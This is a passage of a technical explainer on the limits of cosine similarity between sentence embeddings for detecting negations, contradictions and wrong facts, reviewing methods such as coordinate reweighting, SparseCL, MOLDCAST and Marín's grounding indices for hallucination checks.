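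Cao also used a harder test, SemAntoNeg, in which an encoder must pick the one true paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations with antonyms. Two older encoders averaged 33.3 percent, the score expected from guessing, and eight newer ones averaged 58.6 percent. An encoder built on a language model with 7 billion parameters scored 81.8 percent, but another of about the same size scored only 58.5 percent, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

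In *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025) automatically rewrote short descriptions of programming tasks in several ways. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the original and altered text for two encoders, the second from OpenAI.

| Second text | all-mpnet-base-v2 | text-embedding-3-large |
|---|---|---|
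| Original with synonyms | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Original with a negation added or removed | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Original with antonyms | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| French translation | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated description | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Both encoders give related texts much higher similarity scores than unrelated ones, but among related texts, reversing the meaning changes the score little. With all-mpnet-base-v2, a negated sentence scores on average as more similar to the original than a version that uses synonyms, and much more similar than a faithful translation.

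Negation can be even harder to detect from embedding direction in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about Fulbright grants with a version that adds only the words "very well". With the SONAR encoder, the paper reports a cosine of 0.96 between the two versions, and 0.98 after one of them is negated.

Replacing cosine with another formula helps little. For unit vectors, ordinary distance ranks pairs in the same order as cosine, as Schubert (2021) notes in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*. Nikiema and colleagues found almost no change when they used distance instead of cosine on text. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports gains from other measures on encoders whose vectors are crowded together, but practically none on those whose vectors are well spread. Among the seven datasets in that paper,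 cosine did worst on SNLI and MultiNLI, where the task was to separate entailed pairs from all others.

### Wording or meaning

These results could mean that encoders barely represent negation, or that shared wording masks it. Negating a sentence usually adds a word or two and keeps the rest, while a paraphrase replaces most of the words. The Jaccard index measures overlap by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. "The clinic opened in 2015" and "The clinic opened in 2005" contradict each other but share four of six words, an overlap of 0.67. "It has been open since 2015" agrees with the first sentence but shares only the year with it, one word of ten, for an overlap of 0.10.

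Frias built a test to separate the two explanations. Each of 20 original texts, mostly short instructions, had four variants, one for each combination of same or opposite meaning and similar or different wording. Nine encoder configurations scored the pairs in two tasks, giving 18 results.

In ordinary writing, reversals tend to be worded like the original and agreements tend to be worded differently. When Frias compared only pairs of this kind, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 results, meaning that every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every agreement did. With wording balanced, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling reversals from paraphrases with equally high overlap. Their scores reflect the difference in meaning, but in ordinary text the difference in wording affects them more.

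This also explains why no single threshold works well. The best thresholds for similarly worded and differently worded pairs differed by a median of 0.26. At five thresholds taken from software and published advice, balanced accuracy ranged from 45 to 70 percent, with a median of 52.5, barely better than guessing. Frias tried to correct for wording by combining cosine with word overlap in one formula, fitted to the balanced texts. The formula's balanced accuracy was 75 percent on one new set of texts but only 53 percent on another, which was written without access to Frias's other texts.

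Frias also examined a working system meant to raise an alarm when a rewrite changed the meaning of an instruction. It missed all 56 harmful changes. One of them turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug", but the cosine was 0.96, and the system raised an alarm only below 0.60. Changed quantities and units were even harder to detect than negations, with AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.07 on the two sets of texts, compared with about 0.44 on both for negations. This suggests that an error like "It opened in 2005" would also be hard to catch.

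The experiment is small, with ten pairs for each combination of task, meaning and wording, and only one person checked the labels. A language model generated the texts, so the exact figures may not carry over to other material. However, the explanation accounts for a result that seems to contradict Cao's. *Focus On Facts* (2026) reports that contradictions were the least similar pairs on average when an ordinary encoder was tested on 9,824 SNLI test pairs, with a mean cosine of 0.30, compared with 0.43 for neutral pairs and 0.52 for entailment.

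However, SNLI's contradictions are unusual in their wording. The workers often described a completely different scene, as in the instructions' example, where dogs running through a field become pets on a couch. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) ranked all SNLI pairs by word overlap and found that only 8.5 percent of the top 1,000 were contradictions, against about a third of the whole dataset. A low cosine for contradictions in SNLI may therefore reflect different words more than opposed meanings. An answer that copies a sentence from its reference but gets the year wrong is much more like Cao's negations. *Focus On Facts* also trained an encoder to concentrate on facts and ignore style, which raised the three averages to 0.89, 0.86 and 0.80 and brought them even closer together.

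### Entailment has a direction

Better training might reduce these errors, but some limits follow from the definition of cosine. The dot product of two vectors doesn't depend on their order, so cos(u, v) always equals cos(v, u), whereas swapping premise and hypothesis can change an entailment label.

Consider these two sentences:

- A: "The clinic opened in 2015."
- B: "The clinic opened in 2015 and charges nothing."

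If B is the reference, answer A is supported, but if A is the reference, answer B contains an invented claim. The cosine is the same in both cases, say 0.85. A threshold of 0.8 accepts both answers and a threshold of 0.9 rejects both, so every threshold misclassifies one of them. Training cannot change this as long as one encoder handles both texts in the same way. Wang and Isola's analysis assumes that the training pairs are symmetric, with (x, y) as likely to occur as (y, x).

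The argument doesn't apply to contradiction, because if A contradicts B then B contradicts A. It also fails for a system with separate encoders for references and answers, since swapping the texts would change both vectors.

### Two sentences that contradict a third

Since negations lie so close to the originals, one might try reading a very high cosine as a sign of contradiction. Xu and colleagues explain why this can't work in general. Take three sentences:

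- A: "The clinic opened in 2015."
- B: "The clinic has been open since 2015."
- C: "The clinic opened in 2005."

If closeness in direction indicated contradiction, A and B would both have to lie close to C, because both contradict it. Two vectors that are close to a third are also fairly close to each other, so A and B would appear to contradict each other even though they agree.

Xu and colleagues call cosine "transitive", which is only roughly true. Schubert gives the exact lower limit:

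cos(A, B) ≥ cos(A, C) · cos(C, B) − √[(1 − cos²(A, C)) · (1 − cos²(C, B))]

If A and B each have a cosine of 0.94 with C, their cosine with each other must be at least 0.884 − 0.116, or about 0.77. Each is about 19.95° from C, so they can be at most about 39.9° apart. If the threshold for contradiction is 0.94, A and B could still fall below it. If each instead has a cosine of 0.99 with C, the minimum rises to 0.96, so A and B can differ much less in direction.

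The geometry alone thus allows an encoder to keep A and B apart, but contrastive training pulls paraphrases together. A sentence copied exactly from the reference always has a cosine of 1 with it, so a rule that treats the highest cosines as contradictions would reject an exact quotation.

Reserving a middle range of cosines for contradictions would avoid that absurdity. In Cao's polar bear example, however, the negation has a cosine of 0.94, which is between the paraphrase at 0.82 and an exact copy, which would have 1. Supported sentences would therefore lie on both sides of the range, and unrelated ones would also lie below it.

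### Why contradiction is not the opposite direction

Two contradictory sentences can have embeddings that point in opposite directions, with a cosine near −1, but this is impossible for every pair among three or more sentences that all contradict one another. For example, three sentences might give a clinic's opening year as 2005, 2010 and 2015. If the vectors for 2005 and 2010 both pointed exactly opposite to the vector for 2015, they would point in the same direction as each other, even though the clinic cannot have opened in both years.

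The general limit is that k unit vectors cannot all have pairwise cosines below −1/(k − 1). To prove it, add the vectors u₁ to u_k and calculate the squared length of the sum:

‖u₁ + … + u_k‖² = k + 2 Σ_{i<j} cos(u_i, u_j)

The k comes from multiplying each vector by itself, since each has length one. The other term covers the k(k − 1)/2 different pairs, each counted twice. If every cosine were below −1/(k − 1), that term would be less than

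2 × k(k − 1)/2 × (−1/(k − 1)) = −k

and the squared length would be negative, which is impossible. The same calculation shows that the *average* cosine over all pairs can't be below −1/(k − 1) either.

| Mutually exclusive claims (k) | Lowest cosine that all pairs can share | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° |
| 100 | −0.010 | 90.6° |

Vectors can reach these limits exactly. Three vectors reach −0.5 when they point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. For larger k, vectors reach the limit for that k when they point from the centre of a regular simplex, the equivalent shape in more dimensions, to its corners, as *Large signed sums of unit vectors* (2026) confirms.

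The hundred sentences from "The clinic opened in 1925" to "The clinic opened in 2024" all contradict one another, but their average pairwise cosine can't be lower than −0.010, which corresponds to nearly a right angle. Some pairs could still point in opposite directions, but only if other pairs were closer together. A detector that looks for strongly negative cosines would therefore miss many of the contradictions.

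If embeddings were spread evenly, unrelated texts would also lie at roughly right angles to each other. According to Tacheny, their cosines would scatter around 0 by roughly 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. For an encoder with 384 coordinates this is about 0.05, five times the distance between −0.010 and zero. A sentence with the wrong year could then have the same cosine with the reference as a sentence about football. In practice, sentences that give different years share their topic and nearly all their words, so real encoders place them much closer together than this limit requires.

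*On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that a widely used contrastive loss is lowest when every negative pair has a cosine of −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of training examples. With a million examples, that is about −0.000001. At that minimum, a contradictory pair and an unrelated pair have the same cosine if both served as negatives.

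### What the vectors may still contain

All three arguments concern a single cosine between two fixed vectors. The vectors themselves may still contain information about contradiction. Suppose the embeddings of "The clinic opened in 2015" and its negation are unit vectors that match in every coordinate except one, which is 0.1 for the first sentence and −0.1 for the second. Their cosine is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so they point in almost the same direction, but the sign of that one coordinate distinguishes them.

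Real embeddings are less tidy, but some evidence suggests that negation changes them in a regular way. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines the text encoder of a model that matches captions with images. It subtracts the embedding of each concept from the embedding of the same concept with "not" in front. The difference is about 31 percent as long as an embedding, and the differences for separate concepts have an average cosine of 0.62 with each other. If the encoder ignored "not", there would be no difference, and if the effect were random, the average cosine would be near zero. A shift of this size is still easy to miss in a similarity score, because two unit vectors that are 0.31 apart have a cosine of 0.95.

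The phrases in that study were very short, and full sentences may behave less regularly. But Cao improved encoders' handling of negation by giving some coordinates more weight, without retraining the encoders, so their vectors must already have contained some information about negation. Wrong dates may be harder to detect this way, because "not" does much the same thing in every sentence, whereas changing 2015 to 2005 may not shift the embedding in the same direction as changing it to 2019.

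## Building vectors that register contradiction

If embeddings contain information about negation that cosine similarity barely uses, developers can change the comparison, the vectors or both. The methods described here range from slightly correcting cosine similarity to replacing it with a different score. All of them encode each text separately, so a program can store and reuse the vectors of a large collection.

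### Reweighting the coordinates

Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and gives each coordinate of its embeddings a weight. The weights come from training triplets, each consisting of a text T, a paraphrase P and a negation N. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so the difference between two cosines is one too:

cos(T, P) − cos(T, N) = v_1 + v_2 + … + v_D

v_k = T_k P_k / (‖T‖ ‖P‖) − T_k N_k / (‖T‖ ‖N‖)

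If v_k is positive, coordinate k helps to place the paraphrase closer than the negation. Cao averages each v_k over the triplets, divides the averages by the largest one to get v̄_k, and computes the weights:

w_k = exp(a v̄_k) / Σ_i exp(a v̄_i)

The program multiplies every embedding by the weights, coordinate by coordinate, before taking the cosine. The constant a controls how unequal the weights are, and a = 0 gives ordinary cosine.

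In an invented example with three coordinates, let T = (8, 4, 1), the paraphrase P = (8, 1, 4) and the negation N = (8, 4, −1). Each vector has length 9. The paraphrase has a cosine of 72/81 = 0.89 with T, and the negation has 79/81 = 0.98. The three values of v_k are 0, −12/81 and 5/81, which become 0, −2.4 and 1 after division by the largest. With a = 1, the weights are 0.26, 0.02 and 0.71. The paraphrase's cosine then falls to 0.82 and the negation's to 0.79, so the paraphrase now correctly scores higher.

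On real sentences the gain was modest. In a test of choosing a paraphrase over a simple negation, the weights raised the average accuracy of eight general-purpose encoders from 77.3 to 81.9 percent. They also lowered the correlation between cosine similarity and human similarity ratings from 86.6 to 85.7, where 100 is perfect. Cao therefore applies the weights only in tasks that depend on negation and keeps the original embeddings for everything else.

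The same weights added only 2.4 points on SemAntoNeg, a harder test that mixes negations with antonyms. Weights learned from 200 of SemAntoNeg's own examples added 14.5 points, and using 1,000 examples raised the gain by only another 1.4. So the useful coordinates seem to depend partly on how a sentence expresses negation. A weighted cosine is still a cosine between two vectors, so swapping premise and hypothesis doesn't change the score, and two sentences that lie very close to a third must lie fairly close to each other.

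The obvious alternative is to retrain the encoder. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes encoders trained further on triplets written by a language model, which did much better on negation tests and about as well as before on general ones. Other attempts had side effects. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026), training on many similar hard examples made encoders more sensitive to which side an argument took but could damage their representation of its topic, though more varied examples reduced the problem. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) concerns training encoders to notice negations, swapped roles and misplaced modifiers, which, according to the title, makes dense retrieval generalize less well.

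### A classifier that reads both vectors

Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT on NLI data with a small classifier in place of cosine. It receives the embeddings u and v and the absolute difference between them in each coordinate:

o = softmax(W(u, v, |u − v|))

W is a table of learned weights. With 768 coordinates per embedding and three labels, it has 3 × 768 × 3 = 6,912 entries. If two embeddings differ only in one coordinate, which is 0.1 in one and −0.1 in the other, then |u − v| is 0.2 in that coordinate and 0 everywhere else. A weight of 50 on that coordinate of |u − v| would add 10 to the contradiction logit, enough to decide the label.

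Splitting W into three blocks shows where the comparison happens:

logits = W₁u + W₂v + W₃|u − v|

Only the last term, which uses |u − v|, compares the two texts. W₂v depends on the hypothesis alone, so it can encode the kind of shortcut that lets classifiers predict NLI labels without the premise. But |u − v| is the same in either order, so without the first two terms the classifier could not treat the premise and hypothesis differently.

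Reimers and Gurevych found that the difference was the most important input. Embeddings trained without it scored 66.0, and those trained with it scored 80.8. These scores are correlations between cosine similarity and human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100. They used the classifier only to train the embeddings, then discarded it. The Sentence Transformers documentation page *Natural Language Inference* now calls the good embeddings from this method "rather coincidental". It recommends a loss that pulls entailed sentences together and pushes contradictions away, again for use with cosine similarity.

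*WikiCheck* (2021), a fact-checking service based on Wikipedia, still uses a classifier. It encodes a claim once, compares it with stored embeddings of Wikipedia sentences, and labels each sentence as supporting the claim, refuting it or not providing enough information.

An older experiment gives an idea of how much accuracy a network loses by encoding each sentence separately. In *Recurrent Neural Network-Based Sentence Encoder with Gated Attention for Natural Language Inference* (2017), a network that did this reached 73.5 percent accuracy on MultiNLI. A network with attention between the two sentences reached 76.8 percent. Removing the difference and the coordinate-by-coordinate product of the sentence vectors from the first network lowered its accuracy to 69.7 percent. All three networks predate BERT, so the gap may well be different for current models.

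### SparseCL and the shape of the difference

Xu and colleagues start from the idea that a contradiction changes one fact and leaves the rest alone. If each embedding coordinate represented one piece of meaning, contradictory sentences would differ strongly in a few coordinates, while paraphrases might differ slightly in many. Real coordinates don't separate meaning this neatly, so SparseCL trains an encoder to produce this pattern. It reverses the usual training roles, using contradictions as positive pairs and paraphrases as hard negatives.

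SparseCL measures the pattern with *Hoyer sparsity*. For a difference vector x = h₁ − h₂ with d coordinates,

H(x) = (√d − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates and ‖x‖₂ is the ordinary length. H is 1 if only one coordinate of the difference is nonzero and 0 if all the coordinates have the same absolute value. The table shows three invented differences between unit vectors with nine coordinates.

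| Non-zero coordinates of the difference | ‖x‖₁ | ‖x‖₂ | Hoyer sparsity | Cosine of the two embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (3 − 1)/2 = 1 | 0.82 |
| four of 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 | 0.82 |
| nine of 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | (3 − 3)/2 = 0 | 0.82 |

All three differences have the same length, so cosine cannot distinguish them. Sparsity also allows two paraphrases to contradict the same third sentence without contradicting each other, because each can differ from that sentence in a few coordinates while the two differ from each other in many.

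But H does not depend on the size of the difference between two embeddings, and an unrelated text could also produce a sparse difference. SparseCL therefore multiplies H by a tuned constant α and adds it to the cosine from a separate ordinary encoder, so that the highest-scoring texts are on the same topic but disagree. The best α for one encoder ranged from 0.18 to 4.82 across three datasets, so a user would need labelled examples to set it.

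Xu and colleagues tested SparseCL on search. For two of their three datasets, GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases and three contradictions of each passage. Given one paraphrase, the program had to rank the contradictions above everything else, including the other paraphrases. They scored the rankings with NDCG@10, which is 1 when the correct passages fill the top places among the first ten results. With one common encoder, adding H raised NDCG@10 from 0.600 to 0.909 on passages from MSMARCO and from 0.595 to 0.967 on passages from HotpotQA. On ArguAna, where the task is to find the best counter-argument in a debate, it rose only from 0.658 to 0.704.

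In another experiment, Xu and colleagues removed contradictions from a collection by comparing its passages with known correct ones, which is close to checking answers against a reference. On the HotpotQA data, the share of planted contradictions that appeared among the first ten search results fell from 44 to 2 percent. However, they always removed the three highest-scoring passages for each correct one, which was exactly the number of contradictions they had planted. The number of contradictions in a generated answer is not known in advance and may be zero.

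### MOLDCAST's slots

*MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, December 2026) describes each text by a set of learned *slots*. Every slot has a *commitment* between 0 and 1, which indicates whether the text fills the slot, and a *value*, which is a short list of numbers. Two texts clash if both fill a slot but have different values for it.

To check an answer, let the query q be the generated sentence and the stored passage d be a sentence from the reference. In slot c, the query has commitment a_c and value x_c, and the passage has commitment b_c and value y_c. With n slots, the clash is

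K(q, d) = (1/n) Σ_c a_c b_c ‖x_c − y_c‖²

The score for ranking passages is the ordinary cosine plus α times this clash. Computing the clash slot by slot would be slow for a large collection, but it can be rewritten. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖x_c − y_c‖² = ‖x_c‖² + ‖y_c‖² − 2 x_c · y_c

Multiplying by a_c b_c and grouping the factors by text turns each slot's term into

a_c · (b_c‖y_c‖²) + (a_c‖x_c‖²) · b_c − 2(a_c x_c) · (b_c y_c)

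In each product, the first factor depends only on the query and the second only on the passage. Joining the factors for all slots gives two vectors:

k(q) = (1/n) [a_c, a_c‖x_c‖², −2a_c x_c]

m(d) = [b_c‖y_c‖², b_c, b_c y_c]

Their dot product is exactly K(q, d). Appending the ordinary embeddings and scaling the clash part by α makes the whole score a single dot product, which standard search software can compute over an entire collection. SparseCL's sparsity can't be written as a dot product, so SparseCL first selects 1,000 passages by cosine and then reranks them.

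Suppose there is one slot, its value is a single number, and both texts fully commit to it. The reference, "The clinic opened in 2015", has the value 3, so its stored vector is (9, 1, 3). "It opened in 2005" has the value 5, so its query vector is (1, 25, −10). The clash is their dot product, 9 + 25 − 30 = 4, which equals (5 − 3)². "It has been open since 2015" also has the value 3, so its query vector is (1, 9, −6) and the clash is 9 + 9 − 18 = 0. If the reference does not commit to the slot, its stored vector is (0, 0, 0) and the clash is 0 for any query.

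The last case should keep the checker from mistaking unsupported sentences for contradictions. For example, "Treatment is free" would fill a slot that the reference leaves empty. However, the trained models did not learn to leave slots empty and filled every slot for every passage. The clash is also the same when the two texts are swapped, which suits contradiction but means that K cannot show which text entails the other.

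### Taking away the query

MOLDCAST performed about as well as SparseCL on SparseCL's three datasets. Two of the slots Banerjee and Usbeck examined had learned distinctions that don't require comparing two texts. One ordered passages by how much negation they contained, and the other separated GPT-4's contradictions from genuine descriptions by features such as placeholder names ("John Doe") and belittling claims.

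They measured this shortcut by replacing each query's learned vector with the average over all queries. The cosine part of the score still compared the query with each passage, but the learned part depended only on the passage. MOLDCAST kept 79 to 95 percent of its gain over cosine. SparseCL kept 79 percent on ArguAna, 63 percent on HotpotQA and 28 percent on MSMARCO. Much of the apparent skill at finding contradictions therefore came from recognising how generated contradictions are written, much as NLI classifiers can guess labels from the hypothesis alone. Xu and colleagues had tried to prevent one such shortcut by removing all human-written passages from the collections, but GPT-4's paraphrases and contradictions still differed in style.

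Banerjee and Usbeck then built a test from the real Wikipedia edits in VitaminC. Each test pair consists of two nearly identical sentences, a and b, one of which supports a claim while the other refutes it. The queries are paraphrases of both sentences, made by translating them into German and back. The paraphrase of a should retrieve b, and vice versa, so a scoring method that ranks the same sentence higher for both queries can be right for at most one of them. About 61 percent of the 3,932 test queries involve a changed number, 21 percent a changed name, and only 1 percent an added or removed negation.

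| Method | Contradicting sentence ranked above the agreeing one | Same, with the query's learned vector averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1.2% | not applicable |
| SparseCL | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| MOLDCAST | 39.9% | 12.5% |

MOLDCAST is clearly ahead, and most of its gain now depends on the query. But it still does worse on these pairs than random guessing, which would get 50 percent right. This is because its score includes cosine, which is nearly always higher for the agreeing sentence, and the clash outweighs that difference in only two out of five cases.

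SparseCL's sparsity hardly helped. Its median was 0.209 for contradictions and 0.210 for agreeing sentences, compared with 0.63 and 0.28 on HotpotQA. Banerjee and Usbeck think this happened because the paraphrased queries differ from both sentences in many words, so one changed fact barely affects how concentrated the difference is. A generated answer usually rewords its reference too, so a checker would have the same problem.

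### Fingerprints of numbers

MOLDCAST's advantage on the Wikipedia edits comes largely from recording which numbers a sentence mentions. Banerjee and Usbeck put the numbers from 1 to 100, in digits and in words, into five sentence templates, such as one about a town's residents and one about a team's wins. The same number in two different templates clashed only about 5 percent as much as two different numbers. Pairs of numbers with the same last digit clashed about a quarter less than other pairs.

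The size of the gap between two numbers made no difference, so 6 contradicted 7 as much as it contradicted 90. A checker built on MOLDCAST might therefore flag an answer that rounds 1,250 patients to "about 1,200" as readily as one that gives 9,000.

The same results suggest other likely errors, which the experiment did not test. An answer that swaps two correct figures might hardly clash with its reference, because both contain the same numbers. An added detail such as "The clinic has 40 beds" might clash with a reference that gives no number of beds, because the slots are never empty. If the reference says 2015, "It opened in 2005" could be harder to detect as an error than "It opened in 2006", because 2005 and 2015 end in the same digit.

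### Stored information and the comparison rule

Several experiments show that vectors can contain information that cosine similarity misses. Reimers and Gurevych found that averaged BERT vectors did worse than averages of older word vectors when compared by cosine, with correlations of 54.8 and 61.3 respectively. In other tasks, classifiers trained on the same kinds of vectors were more accurate with BERT's, at 84.9 percent against 81.5 percent. Reimers and Gurevych explain that cosine treats all coordinates equally, while a classifier can weight some more heavily.

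*Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) reports a similar gap for sentiment in eleven encoders released since 2021. A simple classifier could tell positive from negative sentences with up to 91.3 percent accuracy. But the average cosine similarity between two sentences with the same sentiment was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than between two with opposite sentiments.

In the image-matching model studied in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, adding "not" shifts text embeddings in a consistent direction (mean pairwise cosine of 0.62). Ranking images by that direction alone put an image without the object above one with it 70 percent of the time. But the model's ordinary similarity score ranked images almost identically for "a dog" and "no dog", with a rank correlation of 0.94 across object categories. For queries of the form "no X", it ranked an image without the object above one with it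 only 11 percent of the time. Five versions trained further on negation or similar distinctions did so 9 to 19 percent of the time. Estimating the probability p that the object is present and then scoring images by 1 − p raised the figure to 89 percent without changing the encoder.

A better rule can't fix every case. For "neither X nor Y", the part of the embedding that the two objects did not explain pointed towards images that contained them, so amplifying it could not help. Detecting a "not" is also easier than detecting a contradiction, because a negated sentence can agree with the reference, as "The clinic did not open in 2005" does when the reference gives 2015. MOLDCAST's polarity slot worked on the older datasets only because the contradictions there happened to contain more negation.

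SparseCL and MOLDCAST both change the comparison rule and train a new encoder, so their gains don't show how much information about contradiction an ordinary embedding already contained. Their results on Wikipedia edits show that both the rule and the encoder matter. SparseCL's rule fails when its vectors do not concentrate a changed fact in a few coordinates, and MOLDCAST's rule cannot recover the size of a number that its values do not record. An entailment classifier processes both texts together, but an encoder compresses each one separately and may discard a detail needed for the comparison. Stored vectors are still faster. In Xu and colleagues' timings, comparing a query with 100 stored embeddings took about 0.003 seconds, against 0.88 seconds for a cross-encoder.

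## Using the direction from question to answer

Most of the checks described so far compare an answer with a reference. They use the question only to complete a bare answer such as "2015", if they use it at all. Javier Marín has proposed two measures that also use the question's embedding. The first compares the answer's angle to the question with its angle to the reference. The second compares the displacement from question to answer with the displacements of answers known to be good, so it needs no reference.

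### The Semantic Grounding Index

Marín (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, starts from an idea called "semantic laziness". When a model fails to use a retrieved document, its answer should stay close to the question instead of moving towards the document. For a question q, a reference c and an answer r, the index is

SGI = θ(r, q) / θ(r, c)

where θ is the angle between two embeddings. A value above 1 means that the answer is closer to the reference than to the question.

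Suppose the question is "When did the clinic open?", the date in the reference is 2015, and the question and reference embeddings are 50° apart. The angles in the table are invented, but those for the two dates match the cosines of 0.80 and 0.90 in the earlier clinic example.

| Answer | Angle to question | Angle to reference | SGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has been open since 2015 | 60° | 37° | 1.62 |
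| The clinic opened when the town needed one | 30° | 50° | 0.60 |
| It opened in 2005 | 60° | 26° | 2.31 |

The index correctly gives the evasive answer a low score, but it gives the answer with the wrong date the highest score because that answer's wording is closest to the reference.

The angles obey a triangle inequality, which limits how far the index can move from 1:

|θ(r, q) − θ(r, c)| ≤ θ(q, c)

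If the question and reference are only 5° apart and the answer is 40° from the reference, the answer must be between 35° and 45° from the question. The index then lies between 0.875 and 1.125 whatever the answer contains. Marín therefore predicted that the index would work better when the question and reference are far apart, and tested this prediction on 5,000 examples from HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT was prompted to write false answers. AUROC was 0.72 for the third of examples with the smallest angles between question and reference, and 0.83 for the third with the largest.

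### Plain cosine does better

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) extended the test to 10,000 HaluEval examples. The mean index was 1.18 for correct answers and 0.91 for hallucinated ones. The index's AUROC averaged 0.805 over five encoders, compared with 0.748 for a small NLI classifier and 0.941 for plain cosine similarity. The paper defines its cosine baseline as the similarity between question and answer. If the same definition applies here, cosine similarity outperformed the index without using the reference, even though the index was designed to measure use of the reference.

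The December paper already contained a sign of this. It reports effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the typical spread within the groups. The angle to the question alone had a d of 1.39 to 1.62, depending on the encoder, while the full index had a d of 0.92 to 1.28, so dividing by the angle to the reference weakened the signal. Marín concluded that hallucinated answers stand out mainly because they are close to the question, not far from the reference.

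Even the direction of that effect is uncertain. In the December paper, HaluEval's hallucinated answers were closer to the question, but a table in the May 2026 version of the taxonomy paper has the correct answers closer. A user needs to know which is right to set a threshold on this angle. Some labels also changed between the papers. The December results for one encoder, MiniLM, reappear under the name of another, sentence-t5-large. The averages may be unaffected, but the figures for individual encoders are hard to rely on.

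### The Directional Grounding Index

The second measure is for answers without a reference. It begins with a set of N questions with verified answers. For each pair, a program scales both embeddings to length one, subtracts the question's from the answer's, and scales the difference to length one:

δ(q, r) = (r − q) / ‖r − q‖

It averages these displacement directions over the N pairs and scales the average to length one, which gives the mean direction μ. The score of a new answer is the cosine between its displacement and the mean direction:

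DGI = δ(q, r) · μ

Suppose two verified pairs have displacement directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.7, 0.7), which scales to (0.71, 0.71) at length one. A new answer with displacement direction (0.28, 0.96) scores 0.88, and one with (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.14. Groundlens, Marín's software package for both measures, treats scores below 0.30 as weak alignment by default, so it would flag the second answer.

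Once the program has computed μ, checking a new answer takes very little compute because it requires only the embeddings of the question and answer and one dot product. A local version replaces μ with the average over the k verified pairs whose questions are most similar to the new one, which also requires a search through the verified questions.

The mean direction represents how good answers typically differ from their questions, and contains no facts about the new question. Some of that difference may just be the change from a question to a statement, which also occurs in false answers. For a fixed question, the score depends only on the answer's embedding, so two answers with nearly identical embeddings will get nearly identical scores unless both embeddings almost coincide with the question's.

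### Three predicted types

Marín uses this geometry to predict which errors the measures can detect. The central concept is a question's *plausibility region*, the set of embeddings of answers that share the vocabulary, names and sentence structure of a good answer.

A Type I answer ignores the reference and stays near the question, like "The clinic opened when the town needed one". The Semantic Grounding Index should detect it. Type II, *confabulation*, brings in foreign content that takes the answer outside the plausibility region. For example, an answer to how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works might describe the repair of misfolded proteins. The Directional Grounding Index should give such an answer a low score.

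A Type III answer is wrong but lies inside the region. A model asked for the capital of Australia might reply "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". Both are Australian cities and fit the question equally well. Because contrastive training does not reward truth, Marín predicts that the angles between question and answer cannot separate the wrong answer from the right one.

The predictions are partly true by definition. The paper defines a Type I error as an answer with an index below 1, so the index detects every Type I error automatically. It defines a Type III error as a wrong answer that lies among the right ones, and then predicts that position will not distinguish it from them. It is still unknown how many of the errors that models actually make belong to each type. To find out, people would have to sort errors by content before anyone computed an embedding.

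Closeness alone also does not rule out a small but informative difference between two vectors. Marín calls the third prediction a "working hypothesis" and says there is still no formal proof for all contrastively trained encoders. The Groundlens project page nevertheless describes the same limit as a theorem.

### Directions that do not transfer

The first version of the taxonomy paper tested whether a direction learned from one benchmark works on another. The mean direction came from correct answers only. The table gives the AUROC for every combination of two parts of HaluEval and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about popular misconceptions.

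| Direction learned from | Tested on HaluEval questions | Tested on HaluEval dialogue | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The scores on the diagonal are much better than guessing, but the six scores off the diagonal average 0.50, which is no better than guessing. A score of 0.38 means that the detector ranked a hallucinated answer as safer than a correct one more often than not. The three mean directions were almost at right angles, with cosines of −0.15, −0.11 and 0.06.

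Marín attributes this to how benchmark makers produce false answers. A model told to invent something writes in a recognisable style that differs between benchmarks, and a detector may learn that style instead of the falsehood. This could explain the 0.99, but not why the mean directions are unrelated, because the program computed those from correct answers rather than invented ones. The benchmarks also differ in format, and a conversational turn relates to the previous turn differently from how an answer relates to a quiz question. Marín acknowledges that real differences between domains could be responsible.

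Other geometric detectors have a similar weakness. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* describes a synthetic dataset in which correctness, confidence, relevance, coherence and completeness vary separately. Different geometric scores responded to different properties, and many were very sensitive to changes of subject, such as from mathematics to history. A simple normalisation raised AUROC by up to 34 points on tests that mixed domains, so part of the problem may be fixable.

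### Answers invented by a person

To avoid the traces of a model's instructions, Marín switched to false answers written by people. The first set had 142 examples from finance, medicine and law. They followed fixed patterns of redefining a term, inventing an institution or fabricating a mechanism. One expands FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, as "Federal Department of Inflation Control".

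On this set, a single general direction learned from HaluEval's correct answers reached an AUROC of 0.958. The local version, with 15 neighbours, reached 0.965, which was not a significant improvement. The choice of encoder mattered more, with a 384-coordinate encoder scoring 0.80 and two 768-coordinate encoders scoring 0.88 and 0.96.

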